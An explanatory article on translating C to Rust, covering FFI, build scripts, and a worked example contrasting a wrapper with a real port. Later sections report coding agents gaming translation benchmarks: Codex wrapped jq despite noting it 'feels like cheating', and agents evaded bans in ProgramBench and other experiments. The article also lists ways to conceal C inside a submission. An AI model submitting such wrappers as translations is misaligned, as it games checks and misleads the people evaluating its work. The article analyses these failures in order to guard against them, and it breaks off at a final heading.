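# Wrapping the Original C Instead of Translating It to Rust

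## Translating C to Rust, and how Rust calls C

C-to-Rust translation converts software written in C into Rust, a newer language whose compiler rejects most of the memory errors that C allows. Operating systems, cryptographic libraries and embedded controllers still rely on C. Rewriting that code by hand is slow and costly, so researchers and companies have built programs that translate it automatically. They judge a translation mostly by checking whether it produces the same output as the C version on a set of test inputs. But Rust programs can also call compiled C functions, so a translator can pass these tests by leaving the original C in place and calling it from a thin layer of Rust, even though it has translated almost nothing.

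### Why people translate C

A C program requests a block of memory with `malloc` and gives it back with `free`, but the compiler does not check that the program uses the block correctly. The program can write past the end of the block (a buffer overflow), use the block after giving it back (use-after-free), or give it back twice (double free). All three are undefined behaviour, which means the C standard places no requirements on the result. The program may crash, continue with corrupted data, or let an attacker take control through carefully chosen input. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier studies that trace around 70% of the vulnerabilities in large codebases such as Microsoft's products and Android to memory-safety problems in C and C++.

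Engineers have spent decades developing defences that leave the C code unchanged, such as randomised memory layouts and sandboxes. None of these eliminated the underlying kinds of error, according to *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026), which describes the test set of a US defence research programme on automatic translation. In 2025 the US agencies NSA and CISA jointly published guidance on moving to languages that prevent such errors.

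Rust rules out most of these memory errors before the program runs. A single variable owns each value, and the program frees the value's memory when that variable goes out of scope. The compiler rejects any code that would use the value afterwards, which prevents use-after-free and double free. Where C uses a null pointer to represent a missing value, Rust has a type called `Option` that requires the programmer to handle the missing case. The compiler often cannot determine in advance whether an array index will be in range, so it inserts a check that stops the program with an error instead of letting it write out of bounds.

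Rust has the keyword `unsafe` for operations that no compiler can check. The Rust project's textbook lists five things that a programmer may do only in unsafe code: follow a raw pointer (a bare memory address, as in C), call a function marked unsafe, use a global variable that can change, implement an interface marked unsafe, and access the fields of a union (a type whose fields share the same memory). The programmer is responsible for making sure these five operations are safe, while the compiler still performs all its other checks. A function compiled from C counts as unsafe to call by default, because Rust's compiler cannot check what it does.

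Rust code can therefore be as dangerous as the C it came from. In *C-to-Rust Fallacy*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran four translation tools released between 2023 and May 2025 on 116 small C programs with known memory bugs. Of the 464 resulting Rust programs, 177 still had memory bugs from the original C, and the tools introduced 77 new bugs. The C programs came from a test suite written to exhibit such bugs, so the results don't show how often translation fails on ordinary software, and newer translators may well do better.

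A translation should be easy to maintain as well as safe. Okhravi and colleagues therefore rate translations on how idiomatic they are, meaning how closely the code follows the conventions an experienced Rust programmer would expect. Idiomatic code is easier to read and change, and it makes fuller use of the compiler's guarantees.

### Who does the translating

Early automatic translators apply fixed rules. C2Rust, the best known, parses a C program into a syntax tree and writes each construct as equivalent unsafe Rust, with the same raw pointers and the same calls to C's standard library. In an example from Okhravi and colleagues, C2Rust translates a program that prints a greeting into eleven lines that still call C's printing function, while a Rust programmer would need only three lines. Hong and Ryu (2025), in *Automatically Translating C to Rust*, describe the output of automatic tools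 as unsafe and unidiomatic. Other tools, such as Laertes and Crown, start from C2Rust's output and try to replace raw pointers with references that the compiler can check.

Large language models made a different approach possible. In its simplest form, a user asks the model to translate the C code and accepts whatever it returns. Schesch and Ernst call this a query in *Agentic C to Rust translation*. In what they call a conversation, a person or a script compiles the answer, runs tests and sends the error messages back for repair. An agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. The user gives it a goal and a way to measure success, and the agent chooses its own steps.

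Schesch and Ernst built such a translator, ACTOR, from a set of prompts for off-the-shelf coding agents. Its best run, which cost $93, passed 325 of 338 test cases from the TRACTOR benchmark. C2Rust passed 204, and the best single query, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 156. ACTOR's lead over C2Rust comes from one program, SPHINCS+, which computes digital signatures. It accounts for 128 of the cases because the benchmark counts each of its build configurations separately. ACTOR passed all 128, and C2Rust passed none. On the remaining 210 cases, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR passed 197.

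A query returns only text, whereas an agent works in a directory that holds the C source and its build files, and it can run the C compiler, write build instructions and link what it has compiled. ACTOR's second prompt uses this access openly. To check a translated library, the agent writes tests that load the C and Rust versions side by side and compare their answers. An agent would need only the same access to put the original C inside the translation.

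### From source file to running program

A compiler turns a source file, such as `hello.c`, into an object file, `hello.o`, which holds the machine code for that file's functions. An object file is usually incomplete. If `hello.c` calls a function defined in another file, `hello.o` contains the function's name and a gap where its address belongs. The name that identifies a compiled function or variable outside its own file is called a symbol. The linker joins object files into an executable program or a library by matching each missing symbol with a file that defines it and filling in the address.

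A static library (`.a` on Linux) is a bundle of object files, and the linker copies the code it needs into the finished program. A shared library (`.so`) stays a separate file, which the operating system loads when the program runs. Both kinds of library work the same way for C and Rust, because object files from the two languages contain the same kind of machine code and the linker joins them in the same way.

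A function's name in the source can differ from its symbol in the compiled code. Rust's compiler adds extra information to function names, a process called mangling, unless the source code turns it off. C code can also rename functions. Schesch and Ernst saw an agent export a SPHINCS+ function under its source name, `crypto_sign_keypair`, when the symbol in the C library was `SPX_crypto_sign_keypair`. They added a warning about this to ACTOR's prompt.

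### How Rust code calls C

For one piece of compiled code to call another, both must follow the same conventions for where the arguments go, how the result is returned, and which side cleans up afterwards. A set of such conventions is called an application binary interface (ABI). Languages usually call each other's functions through the C ABI, which Rust supports. A call to a function compiled from another language is a foreign-function call, and the mechanism that allows such calls is a foreign function interface (FFI).

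In Rust, the programmer declares the C function in an extern block, such as `unsafe extern "C" { fn hello(); }`. The declaration gives the function's name and types but no body. Rust's *External blocks* compares these declarations to unchecked imports, since the compiler assumes the stated types are correct and the linker finds the function.

C code can also call Rust functions as if they were C functions, if they have the right markings. A Rust library that keeps the symbols and signatures of an old C library can replace it without changes to the programs that use it. Engineers call such a library a drop-in replacement. Okhravi and colleagues require drop-in replacements for the libraries in their benchmark, so even an excellent translation of a library has some unsafe code at its interface with C.

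Rust programmers normally leave compiling and linking to Cargo, Rust's build tool. Cargo builds crates, which are libraries or programs that the compiler handles as single units. Rust's compiler cannot compile C, so a crate that needs C code can include a build script, a small Rust program usually named `build.rs` that Cargo runs just before building the crate. One of the scripts in Rust's *Build Script Examples* runs a C compiler on `hello.c`, packs the object file into a static library, and prints instructions that make Cargo link it. The cc crate, a Rust library for use in build scripts, reduces this to a few lines. According to docs.rs' *Crate cc*, it calls the platform's default C compiler rather than including its own, and produces a static library for Cargo to link.

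All of these are ordinary engineering tools. Rust's *Build Scripts* lists building a bundled C library as the first use for a build script, and the crates `libz-sys` and `openssl-sys` connect Rust programs to two widely used C libraries, zlib for compression and OpenSSL for encryption. Because the two languages link easily, an organisation can also move a large C program to Rust one part at a time. An extern block or a build script in a translated project is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a shortcut.

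### Output tests, scores and rewards

An output test runs the original C and its translation on the same input and compares only their externally visible behavior. For a program, Okhravi and colleagues compare the printed text, error messages and exit code. For a library, they compare the state it leaves behind when a test program calls it. They call a translation functionally correct if everything matches on all the test inputs, and they present this as an empirical standard that covers only what the tests cover. The method is convenient because the original C supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write a specification, and anyone who wants more tests can run the old program on more inputs.

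Benchmarks count these results to produce a score. Luo and colleagues report the percentage of translations whose output matches, which they call computational accuracy, and separately report the percentages that compile and that contain unsafe code. A more accurate model can also use unsafe code more often. On 515 programs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini reached an accuracy of 96.31% and used unsafe code in 5.83% of its translations, while a small model that Luo and colleagues had trained reached 71.07% and used none.

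The same comparison can be used to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a formula gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. For their training method, TRAVEL, Luo and colleagues had a language model write five test inputs for each C function, then ran the C to record its outputs. A translation gets a reward of −1 if it does not compile or if it matches the C outputs on none of the inputs. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of inputs on which it matches, such as 0.6 for three out of five.

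That number makes up half of the reward. The other half comes from a second model that scores the reasoning that led to the translation. Luo and colleagues trained this model on values derived from test results. TRAVEL's prompts include a list of translation rules that steer its search towards safe Rust, but the reward has no explicit term for unsafe code or for which code computes the output.

### Ports and wrappers

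A port is a translation in which Rust code does the work that the original C did. A wrapper is a submitted translation whose Rust code passes the work on to the original C. Rust's documentation includes a build-script example in which Rust code calls a C function that prints "Hello, World!". This is appropriate for teaching build scripts, but if someone asked for a translation of `hello.c` and received the same files, they would have a wrapper. It would get the same score on an output test as three lines of real Rust.

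A wrapper is a degenerate translation because it meets the test for a translation but not the purpose. A buffer overflow in the C remains, and input that reaches the C can still trigger it. The maintainers still need to know C, and they now also have to maintain a layer of Rust and a build script. On a benchmark called RepoMod-Bench, agents have submitted wrappers when the task was a port. This is specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal measure of a task without achieving what the people who set it wanted.

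Output tests even give the wrapper an advantage, because they require the output to match the C exactly, faults included. Schesch and Ernst traced nine of ACTOR's failures to the way programs read their input. In some of these, the C version silently cut off long input or accepted a malformed number because it began with valid digits, and the Rust version failed the test because it handled the input more sensibly. Undefined behaviour is harder still to match, since no Rust program is guaranteed to reproduce what the C happens to do. Schesch and Ernst note that a translator could get around this by delegating to the original C library, but that doing so "compromises safety".

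## One small C library, wrapped and ported

The difference between a wrapper and a port is easiest to see in code. The library below, `tiny`, is a constructed example that belongs to no real project or benchmark. It consists of one file, `tiny.c`:

```c
#include <stddef.h>
#include <stdint.h>

void adler_step(uint32_t *s1, uint32_t *s2, uint8_t byte) {
    *s1 = (*s1 + byte) % 65521;
    *s2 = (*s2 + *s1) % 65521;
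}

uint32_t tiny_checksum(const uint8_t *data, size_t len) {
    uint32_t s1 = 1, s2 = 0;
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        adler_step(&s1, &s2, data[i]);
    return (s2 << 16) | s1;
}

/* label points to a buffer of 16 bytes */
void tiny_set_label(char *label, const char *text) {
    size_t i = 0;
    while (text[i] != '\0') {
        label[i] = text[i];
        i++;
    }
    label[i] = '\0';
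}
```

The function `tiny_checksum` computes Adler-32, a short number that lets the receiver of data check whether it arrived undamaged. *ZLIB Compressed Data Format Specification version 3.3* (Deutsch and Gailly, 1996) defines it by two running sums, both modulo 65521. The first sum starts at 1 and adds each byte. The second starts at 0 and, after each byte, adds the new value of the first. The result holds the second sum in its upper 16 bits and the first in its lower 16.

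The function `tiny_set_label` copies text, and the zero byte that ends every C string, into a 16-byte buffer that the caller supplies. It never checks whether the text fits, so anything longer than 15 characters runs past the end of the buffer.

These two functions are the library's public interface. The third, `adler_step`, is an internal helper, but its definition lacks the `static` keyword that would have kept its name private to the file. The compiled file therefore has three function symbols, which helps an auditor search a binary for leftover C.

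### The wrapper

The wrapper crate keeps `tiny.c` in its `src` directory and adds three files. `Cargo.toml` is the manifest, where Cargo finds the crate's name and dependencies:

```toml
[package]
name = "tiny"
version = "0.1.0"
edition = "2024"

[build-dependencies]
cc = "1.0"
```

Only the build script can use a build dependency. The finished library contains no code from the cc crate, and the manifest has no ordinary dependencies at all. The build script, `build.rs`, has two statements:

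```rust
fn main() {
    cc::Build::new().file("src/tiny.c").compile("tiny");
    println!("cargo::rerun-if-changed=src/tiny.c");
}
```

During `cargo build`, the first statement compiles `tiny.c` into a static library named `libtiny.a` and prints the instructions that make Cargo link it. The second statement makes Cargo repeat the step only if the C file changes. According to Rust's documentation, Cargo hides a build script's output during a normal build, so these instructions appear in the terminal only when the most detailed messages are turned on.

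The last file, `src/lib.rs`, is the only one that a user of the library needs to know about:

```rust
use std::ffi::{c_char, CStr};

unsafe extern "C" {
    fn tiny_checksum(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32;
    fn tiny_set_label(label: *mut c_char, text: *const c_char);
}

pub fn checksum(data: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    unsafe { tiny_checksum(data.as_ptr(), data.len()) }
}

pub fn set_label(label: &mut [u8; 16], text: &CStr) {
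    unsafe { tiny_set_label(label.as_mut_ptr().cast(), text.as_ptr()) }
}
```

The extern block declares the two public C functions. It leaves out `adler_step` because only C code calls it. Since the 2024 edition of Rust, such a block must be marked `unsafe`. According to Rust's *Unsafe extern blocks*, this is because whoever writes the block is responsible for getting the signatures right, and a wrong signature can cause undefined behaviour.

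The two Rust functions below the block only convert arguments. `&[u8]` is a slice, which holds a pointer to a run of bytes and the length of that run. `checksum` passes the pointer and length to C as separate arguments. `&CStr` refers to a string that ends in a zero byte, and `&mut [u8; 16]` to a buffer of exactly 16 bytes that the function may change.

Neither `checksum` nor `set_label` has `unsafe` in its signature. By the convention in Rust's *Foreign Function Interface*, omitting the word guarantees that a function is safe to call with any input. The guarantee holds for `checksum`, because a slice always has the right length, but it is false for `set_label`, even though the compiler accepts both signatures.

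In *Mix in C with Rust*, Henk compiled the small encryption library TweetNaCl with the cc crate and wrapped its hash function in a Rust function that takes a slice and returns 64 bytes. He read the C source to make sure that the original function writes exactly 64 bytes. A tool called bindgen generated the extern block from the library's header file. The work of wrapping a library therefore grows with its number of public functions, rather than with the total amount of code as in porting.

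### The port

The port has no C file and no build script, and its manifest has no build dependencies. Its `src/lib.rs` contains the whole library:

```rust
use std::ffi::CStr;

fn adler_step(s1: u32, s2: u32, byte: u8) -> (u32, u32) {
    let s1 = (s1 + u32::from(byte)) % 65521;
    (s1, (s2 + s1) % 65521)
}

pub fn checksum(data: &[u8]) -> u32 {
    let (mut s1, mut s2) = (1, 0);
    for &byte in data {
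        (s1, s2) = adler_step(s1, s2, byte);
    }
    (s2 << 16) | s1
}

pub fn set_label(label: &mut [u8; 16], text: &CStr) {
    let bytes = text.to_bytes_with_nul();
    label[..bytes.len()].copy_from_slice(bytes);
}
```

The helper now returns the two new sums instead of changing them through pointers. The label function copies the text, including its final zero byte, into a slice of the buffer of the same length. The port contains no unsafe code. Its public functions have the same names and signatures as the wrapper's, so a Rust program could switch from one crate to the other by changing one line of its manifest.

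### The input "abc"

Computers store the letters a, b and c as the numbers 97, 98 and 99. Both crates compute the same sums:

| After byte | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 0 |
| a (97) | 98 | 98 |
| b (98) | 196 | 294 |
| c (99) | 295 | 589 |

Deutsch and Gailly's formula for the second sum of three bytes, 3a + 2b + c + 3, gives 291 + 196 + 99 + 3 = 589, which matches the last row. In hexadecimal, 589 is 24D and the first sum, 295, is 127, so both crates return `0x024D0127`.

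In the wrapper, `checksum` passes the address of the three bytes and the number 3 to the compiled C, which runs the loop. The Rust function then returns the result unchanged. In the port, machine code generated by the Rust compiler runs the loop. Either way, a test can check only the number returned. Bracket Productions' *FFI*, a page of a Rust course, has an even smaller example: a C function that doubles a number, a Rust function that does the same, and a test that passes because their results are equal.

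The port can contain mistakes that the wrapper cannot. If the translator forgets to take the sums modulo 65521, the test on "abc" still passes because neither sum gets near that value. An input must be at least 23 bytes long to expose the mistake. With 23 bytes of value 255, the second sum reaches 70,403. The wrapper gives the right answer for that input because the C code still does the arithmetic.

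### A label that does not fit

The text "temperature-sensor-1" has 20 characters and needs 21 bytes with its terminator. When a program passes it to the wrapper's `set_label`, the C loop copies the characters into positions 0 to 19 and then writes the zero byte at position 20. The buffer ends at position 15, so the last five bytes, "or-1" and the zero, overwrite whatever the program stores right after it.

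This is undefined behaviour, so nobody can say in general what happens next. If the next four bytes hold an integer, on an ordinary PC it may become 825,061,999, which is the characters "or-1" read as an integer. The program may also appear to work, because C code that later prints the label keeps reading until it finds a zero byte and may well print all twenty characters correctly.

The port cannot write outside the buffer. When it tries to take the first 21 bytes of a 16-byte array, Rust's range check fails and the program panics, stopping with an error message. A translator could instead have the port shorten the label to "temperature-sen" and a zero byte, or return an error, which would change the function's signature and the code that calls it. The C code can't be used to choose among these behaviors, because it has no defined result for this input.

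One more line in the wrapper would prevent the overflow:

```rust
assert!(text.to_bytes_with_nul().len() <= 16);
```

With this check before the foreign-function call, `set_label` is safe to call with any input, and the C still does the copying. Careful wrappers contain many such checks, which can make an interface safe without porting the C to Rust. In the Rust guide's example wrapper for the compression library snappy, the Rust code gets the maximum output size from the library and reserves that much memory before calling the compression function.

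*Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) describes a translated function that still reads a string through a raw pointer but is no longer marked `unsafe`, which hides the risk from callers. The paper recommends keeping the `unsafe` marker unless the function fully protects callers from that risk.

### Other ways to include the C

Compiling the source in a build script is the most visible way to put the original C into a submission. There are at least five others, and each needs something different when the crate is built and when the program runs:

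| Route | Needed at build time | Needed at run time |
|---|---|---|
| C source and a build script | The C source and a C compiler | Nothing more |
| Prebuilt archive | `libtiny.a` for the right type of machine, and a link instruction | Nothing more |
| Copy installed on the system | The installed library and a link instruction | The same shared library, unless the linker used a static one |
| Third-party crate that contains the C | The crate, and usually a C compiler | Nothing more, or a shared library if the crate links to one |
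| Library loaded at run time | Nothing from the C project | `libtiny.so` in a place where the program can find it |
| Child process | Nothing from the C project | The compiled C program and permission to start it |

Someone can compile `tiny.c` once, put the prebuilt archive `libtiny.a` in the submission and delete the source. Rust Embedded's *A little C with your Rust* describes declaring the functions and linking the archive as the normal procedure for libraries that already come as static archives. The extern block stays the same. The crate then builds only for the type of processor and operating system the archive was compiled for, because the archive contains machine code.

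Many Linux machines already have common C libraries installed. Rust's build-script examples include a crate that finds the system's copy of zlib and calls its `crc32` checksum function. zlib also has an Adler-32 function, so `checksum` could call that and return `0x024D0127` without using any of `tiny.c`. If the task were to translate zlib itself, a submission like this would wrap the original C without containing any C files.

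**Third-party crate.** A dependency can supply the C code, in which case the submission needs no build script or extern block of its own. By convention, a crate whose name ends in `-sys` links to a C library and declares its functions. The guide to such crates on kornel.ski recommends building the library from source when no installed copy is available, so the same dependency may link to a system library on one computer and compile C on another.

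You can't always tell from a crate's name whether it runs Rust or C. Docs.rs' *Crate flate2* documents a compression library with several interchangeable engines that share the same public functions. The default engine is a port in safe Rust that needs no C compiler, and a setting in the manifest replaces it with one written in C. The language can also depend on the version. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *bzip2 crate switches from C to 100% rust* announced that the `bzip2` crate, which previously used C, uses a Rust implementation by default from version 0.6.0.

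**Run-time loading.** On Linux, a running program can call `dlopen` to open a shared library and `dlsym` to look up a function by name. The Rust code converts the returned address into a function pointer and calls it, which requires unsafe code. The name `tiny_checksum` appears only as a string, not in an extern block, so the linker doesn't resolve it. If the library file is missing, the crate still builds, but the call to `dlopen` fails.

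**Child process.** A program can also start another program, pass on its input and return its output. The library `tiny` would first need a small C program around it. For a C program that people run from the command line, this is a complete "translation":

```rust
use std::process::{exit, Command};

fn main() {
    let status = Command::new("./original")
        .args(std::env::args_os().skip(1))
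        .status()
        .expect("could not start the C program");
    exit(status.code().unwrap_or(1));
}
```

The new process receives the Rust program's arguments and shares its input and output, and the Rust program exits with the new process's exit code. The Rust code contains no `unsafe`, no extern block and no link instruction, and it would work equally well for a C program of any length. Memory errors stay in the child process, so an overlong label could corrupt the C program's memory but not the Rust program's.

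The last two routes need a separate file at run time, but a submission can hide that file too. Rust's `include_bytes!` macro copies any file into the compiled program. The program can write the C library or executable to disk when it starts, then load or run it.

### How C2Rust's output differs

The output of C2Rust, the rule-based translator, looks more like C than the wrapper does. The following version of `tiny_set_label` is hand-written in the style of C2Rust's output:

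```rust
#[no_mangle]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn tiny_set_label(
    mut label: *mut libc::c_char,
    mut text: *const libc::c_char,
) {
    let mut i: libc::size_t = 0;
    while *text.offset(i as isize) as libc::c_int != '\0' as i32 {
        *label.offset(i as isize) = *text.offset(i as isize);
        i = i.wrapping_add(1);
    }
    *label.offset(i as isize) = '\0' as i32 as libc::c_char;
}
```

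The expression `label[i]` has become a raw pointer plus an offset. With the 20-character label, this function writes the same five bytes past the buffer as the C does. The translator cannot add a length check because it doesn't have the buffer's length, as *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) points out.

This version is still a port, because the Rust compiler produces the machine code for the loop and the crate builds without `tiny.c`. Putting `extern "C"` before a function with a body only means that other code can call the function using C's calling convention. C2Rust's output also contains extern blocks, partly because of how the translated files call each other. According to the tool's documentation, Immunant's *C2Rust*, the files import and export functions through the C interface instead of depending on each other like ordinary Rust modules.

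Some of those extern blocks do refer to compiled C, namely the C standard library. *Translating bzip2 with c2rust* (de Vries, 2025) shows a function from the compression program bzip2 that still opens files with C's `open` and `fdopen` after translation. The C version of bzip2 also relied on these functions, which belong to the operating system's libraries and were not part of the code the translator was asked to turn into Rust.

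A programmer can make C code safer after translating it to Rust, whereas wrapping leaves it in C. De Vries takes a sorting function that C2Rust translated using raw pointers, replaces the pointer and length with a slice, and gets the same algorithm in safe Rust. He and his colleagues cleaned up the bzip2 library this way, checking as they went that it still behaved like the original. They started in October 2024 and made the result the default in the `bzip2` crate in June 2025. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *bzip2-rs* reports that it is now faster than the C version. De Vries thought cleaning up the command-line program was not worth the effort, and would rather have left C2Rust's output alone or started from scratch.

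Immunant lists eight significant projects that began with C2Rust and marks five of them as fully safe. The popular Rust crate `serde_yaml` is built on one of the unsafe ones, a translation of the C library libyaml. Galois' *C2Rust* calls the crate "just a wrapper around c2rust-transpiled code", but the wrapped code is Rust. Another programmer has since turned that translation into a fully safe library. Doing the same with the wrapper around `tiny.c` would require translating the C first.

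## Agents that ran the original program on RepoMod-Bench

Coding agents have submitted translations that launch the old program, like the child-process example above. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, including one agent's logged reasoning.

RepoMod-Bench contains 21 open-source projects in eight languages, from a 14-line web service to a 211,000-line calculator. For each project, an agent receives the complete source code in one directory and writes its translation in an empty one. Both directories are in a container that has the compilers and interpreters for both languages. When the agent stops, or after four hours, a script builds the translation and tests it. The tests use only the command line or, for web services, HTTP requests, so they work for a program in any language.

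Li and colleagues hide the tests so that agents cannot write code just to pass them, but this does not protect against a wrapper. They add a project only if its source program passes all of its tests, so an agent that calls the source program can expect a nearly perfect score without knowing any of the tests.

In the first version of the prompt, they asked the agent to translate the program and told it where to put the result and how the script would build and run it. The translation had to produce the same output as the source program, and every command and option had to work the same way. They did not say that the new code had to do the work itself.

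### Ten projects with no rule against shortcuts

Li and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on ten projects without such a rule. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 99.5% of the tests, but only three of its ten submissions were real translations: two small web services and a 19,300-line implementation of the JSON query language JMESPath, which it ported from Go to Rust. Five submissions launched the original program. The other two relied on external libraries or on existing projects that Codex had copied in.

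Borrowed code of this kind does not run the original program, so it may behave differently. AboutCode describes an agent that ported ScanCode, a tool for finding software licences, from Python to Rust. The agent first used an existing Rust library for detecting licences, but the results were worse than ScanCode's. It then copied ScanCode's algorithms more closely. A wrapper around ScanCode would not have had this problem.

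Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attempted real translations of nine of the ten projects and used an external library for the tenth, a parser for the TOML configuration format. Li and colleagues don't report Claude Code's score in this experiment. In a separate experiment, also on an early ten-project version of the benchmark, it passed an average of 66.6% of the tests on its first attempt and 77.6% after five rounds.

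A single bug can greatly change such scores. On tokei, a tool that counts lines of code, Claude Code's first attempt passed 7.6% of the tests and its fifth passed 96.4%, mostly because it had fixed one critical mistake. Judged by score alone, Codex was the better of the two agents, though it had translated only three of ten projects.

### How Codex came to wrap jq

One of the five wrappers was for jq, a command-line tool that filters and edits JSON data. The task was to translate its C source code, 147,000 lines by the benchmark's count, into Go. Li and colleagues print excerpts from Codex's reasoning log for this project.

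At the start of the log, Codex writes that the translation "feels like a big task" and that "achieving identical CLI functionality, including all flags, seems unrealistic". It then writes, "I think about executing the existing jq binary, but that feels like cheating".

In the next excerpt, Codex does not answer the objection. It writes that a wrapper could be easier and adds, "I think users might find it acceptable given the time constraints". It then plans a Go program that finds the compiled jq in the source directory and runs it with the same arguments, which it says "would yield an identical CLI while still staying within requirements". In the last excerpt, Codex reports that it has added such a program.

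The first prompt template contains no deadline. The later experiments had a four-hour limit, and Codex used about 20 minutes per project on average. Its point about the requirements is more accurate. The prompt's list of requirements covers only how to build and run the program and how closely it must match the source version, and a wrapper can meet all of them. The wrapper fails only the instruction to translate, which appears above the list.

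Codex was also right to doubt that it could reproduce jq in full. When a later prompt forbade wrappers, its version passed 4.7% of the tests.

The objection about cheating makes it unlikely that the model simply misunderstood the task. But the log covers one run, and Li and colleagues chose the excerpts. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what determined its choice.

### From launching a program to linking C

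All five wrappers that Li and colleagues counted launched the source program, and the one they describe in detail was written in Go. They report no Rust crate with C linked into it. The preliminary experiment probably included no C-to-Rust task. Li and colleagues name ten projects for the experiment with repeated attempts, and if the preliminary experiment used the same ten, jq was the only one in C.

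Four of those ten projects had Rust as the target language. Codex actually translated one of them, JMESPath, and at most two of the other three could have used borrowed code. So at least one of the five wrappers must have been written in Rust, though it launched a program written in Python, Go or C++.

Li and colleagues mention foreign-function calls among the shortcuts that led them to change the prompt, but they give no separate count. Their tally for Codex already adds up to ten without these calls. They may have counted the calls under another heading, or the calls may have come from other runs.

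The choice of projects also made such calls less likely. Li and colleagues selected programs with a command-line or web interface and excluded libraries that need bindings for a particular language. Linking is the more natural way to reuse a C library, because it has no command line, but a command-line program is easier to launch than to link.

An agent that translates a C library to Rust has much the same opportunity as Codex had with jq, and the same reason to take it, since a real translation takes more work and may fail some of the tests. The experiment is good reason to expect wrappers in C-to-Rust work, but its rate of five in ten can't be applied to a different kind of task.

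Linked C is also harder to remove than a separate program. Deleting the compiled jq from the source directory before the tests breaks Codex's wrapper, but it would not break a Rust program with the C statically linked in.

### A prompt that forbids shortcuts

After the preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues added a list of constraints to the prompt. It forbids four things:

- launching the source program;
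- wrapping or calling the original implementation in any other way;
- using foreign-function calls to run the source code;
- using external libraries that provide the core of the program.

The prompt warns that Li and colleagues will detect violations and score them zero. It also tells the agent to put real translation ahead of passing tests, since a partial translation is worth more than a wrapper that passes every test.

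Li and colleagues used this prompt to run four agents once on each of the 21 projects. The agents were Codex CLI with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode with each of the two models. Codex had the lowest average, 30.4%, and Claude Code had the highest, 48.2%.

The fall from 99.5% to 30.4% exaggerates the effect of the new prompt, because nine of the eleven added projects have more than 50,000 lines of code. A fairer comparison uses only the ten early projects, again assuming they are the ones Li and colleagues list. The table shows the percentage of tests each agent passed under the new prompt. The last row gives the unweighted average of each column. Li and colleagues do not report these averages.

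| Project | Translation | Codex's early submission | Codex, new prompt | Claude Code, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hello-world-api | Python to Java | Real translation | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| task-mgmt-api | Go to Python | Real translation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| tokei | Rust to Go | Wrapper or borrowed code | 100.0 | 87.2 |
| toml | Go to Python | Wrapper or borrowed code | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| charcoal-cli | TypeScript to Python | Wrapper or borrowed code | 81.4 | 1.5 |
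| httpie-xh | Python to Rust | Wrapper or borrowed code | 0.0 | 96.0 |
| jmespath | Go to Rust | Real translation | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| gitleaks | Go to Rust | Wrapper or borrowed code | 5.7 | 91.4 |
| taskwarrior | C++ to Rust | Wrapper or borrowed code | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| jq-gojq | C to Go | Wrapper | 4.7 | 47.9 |
| Average | | | 50.1 | 73.2 |

Codex's score on these ten projects fell by about half. On the seven where it had taken a shortcut, it now averaged 43%. Some of the fall was unrelated to shortcuts. Codex had translated the task manager, `task-mgmt-api`, without a shortcut in the preliminary experiment, but its new version passed none of the tests. With only one run per project, chance failures like this have a large effect on the average.

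Li and colleagues state that the constraints eliminated all shortcuts, but they don't describe auditing the submissions to check this, or any detector to back up the prompt's warning. They evidently looked at some of the code, because they studied why translations failed across all 84 runs and give line counts for several translations.

For most runs, the scores support the claim. A working wrapper would pass almost every test, but only 23 of the 84 runs passed 95% or more, all of them on projects with fewer than 20,000 lines. No agent passed more than 52% on any of the eleven largest projects, which rules out a working wrapper there. The 23 high scores could come from good translations or from unnoticed shortcuts.

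### Bans and threats in other experiments

The new prompt combined a ban, a threat and a stated preference for partial but honest work, so the results can't show which of these changed Codex's behaviour. A small experiment on a different task suggests that the threat may matter more than the ban. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a blog post by a course participant about a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to train another model and cheated in all ten runs.

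Telling o3 that it had to do the training and could not copy the reference model made no difference. The participant then added a line threatening disqualification for any attempt at cheating, and o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. The participant, who used a language model to detect the cheating, thinks the effect of the threat is brittle.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation, but no source code. The agent has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any language. In early trials, agents occasionally cheated, despite a ban, by submitting a wrapper around the compiled program.

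Yang and colleagues then tested four models with unrestricted internet access, but still told them in the prompt not to cheat. Nine language-model judges checked each run for two violations: looking up the program's source code and wrapping the compiled program. A majority of the judges found a violation in 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. For the first three models, looking up source code accounted for 79–95% of the violations, so wrapping accounted for at most about a fifth.

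More specific bans led to new workarounds. Some agents got source code through a package manager such as Cargo instead of downloading it from GitHub. The rules were also hard to state precisely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unsure whether it was allowed to download a library that was in the same repository as the program it had to rebuild. In another run, it read the source code of third-party libraries stored on the machine. Five of the nine judges considered this cheating.

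Yang and colleagues eventually blocked internet access and deleted copies of the original program before testing, which they say fully prevented wrappers. They kept the ban in the prompt, with a threat of disqualification and publication on an "online wall of shame", mainly so that agents would not waste steps on forbidden approaches. The closest item on the list to linking C into a Rust crate is relinking compiled object files found in the workspace. Its inclusion does not mean that an agent had tried it.

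*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) used the same ban and threats in October 2026. Epoch AI prevents wrapping in MirrorCode, its own benchmark of rebuilt programs, by running the tests in an environment without the original program.

### Prompts and evidence for C to Rust

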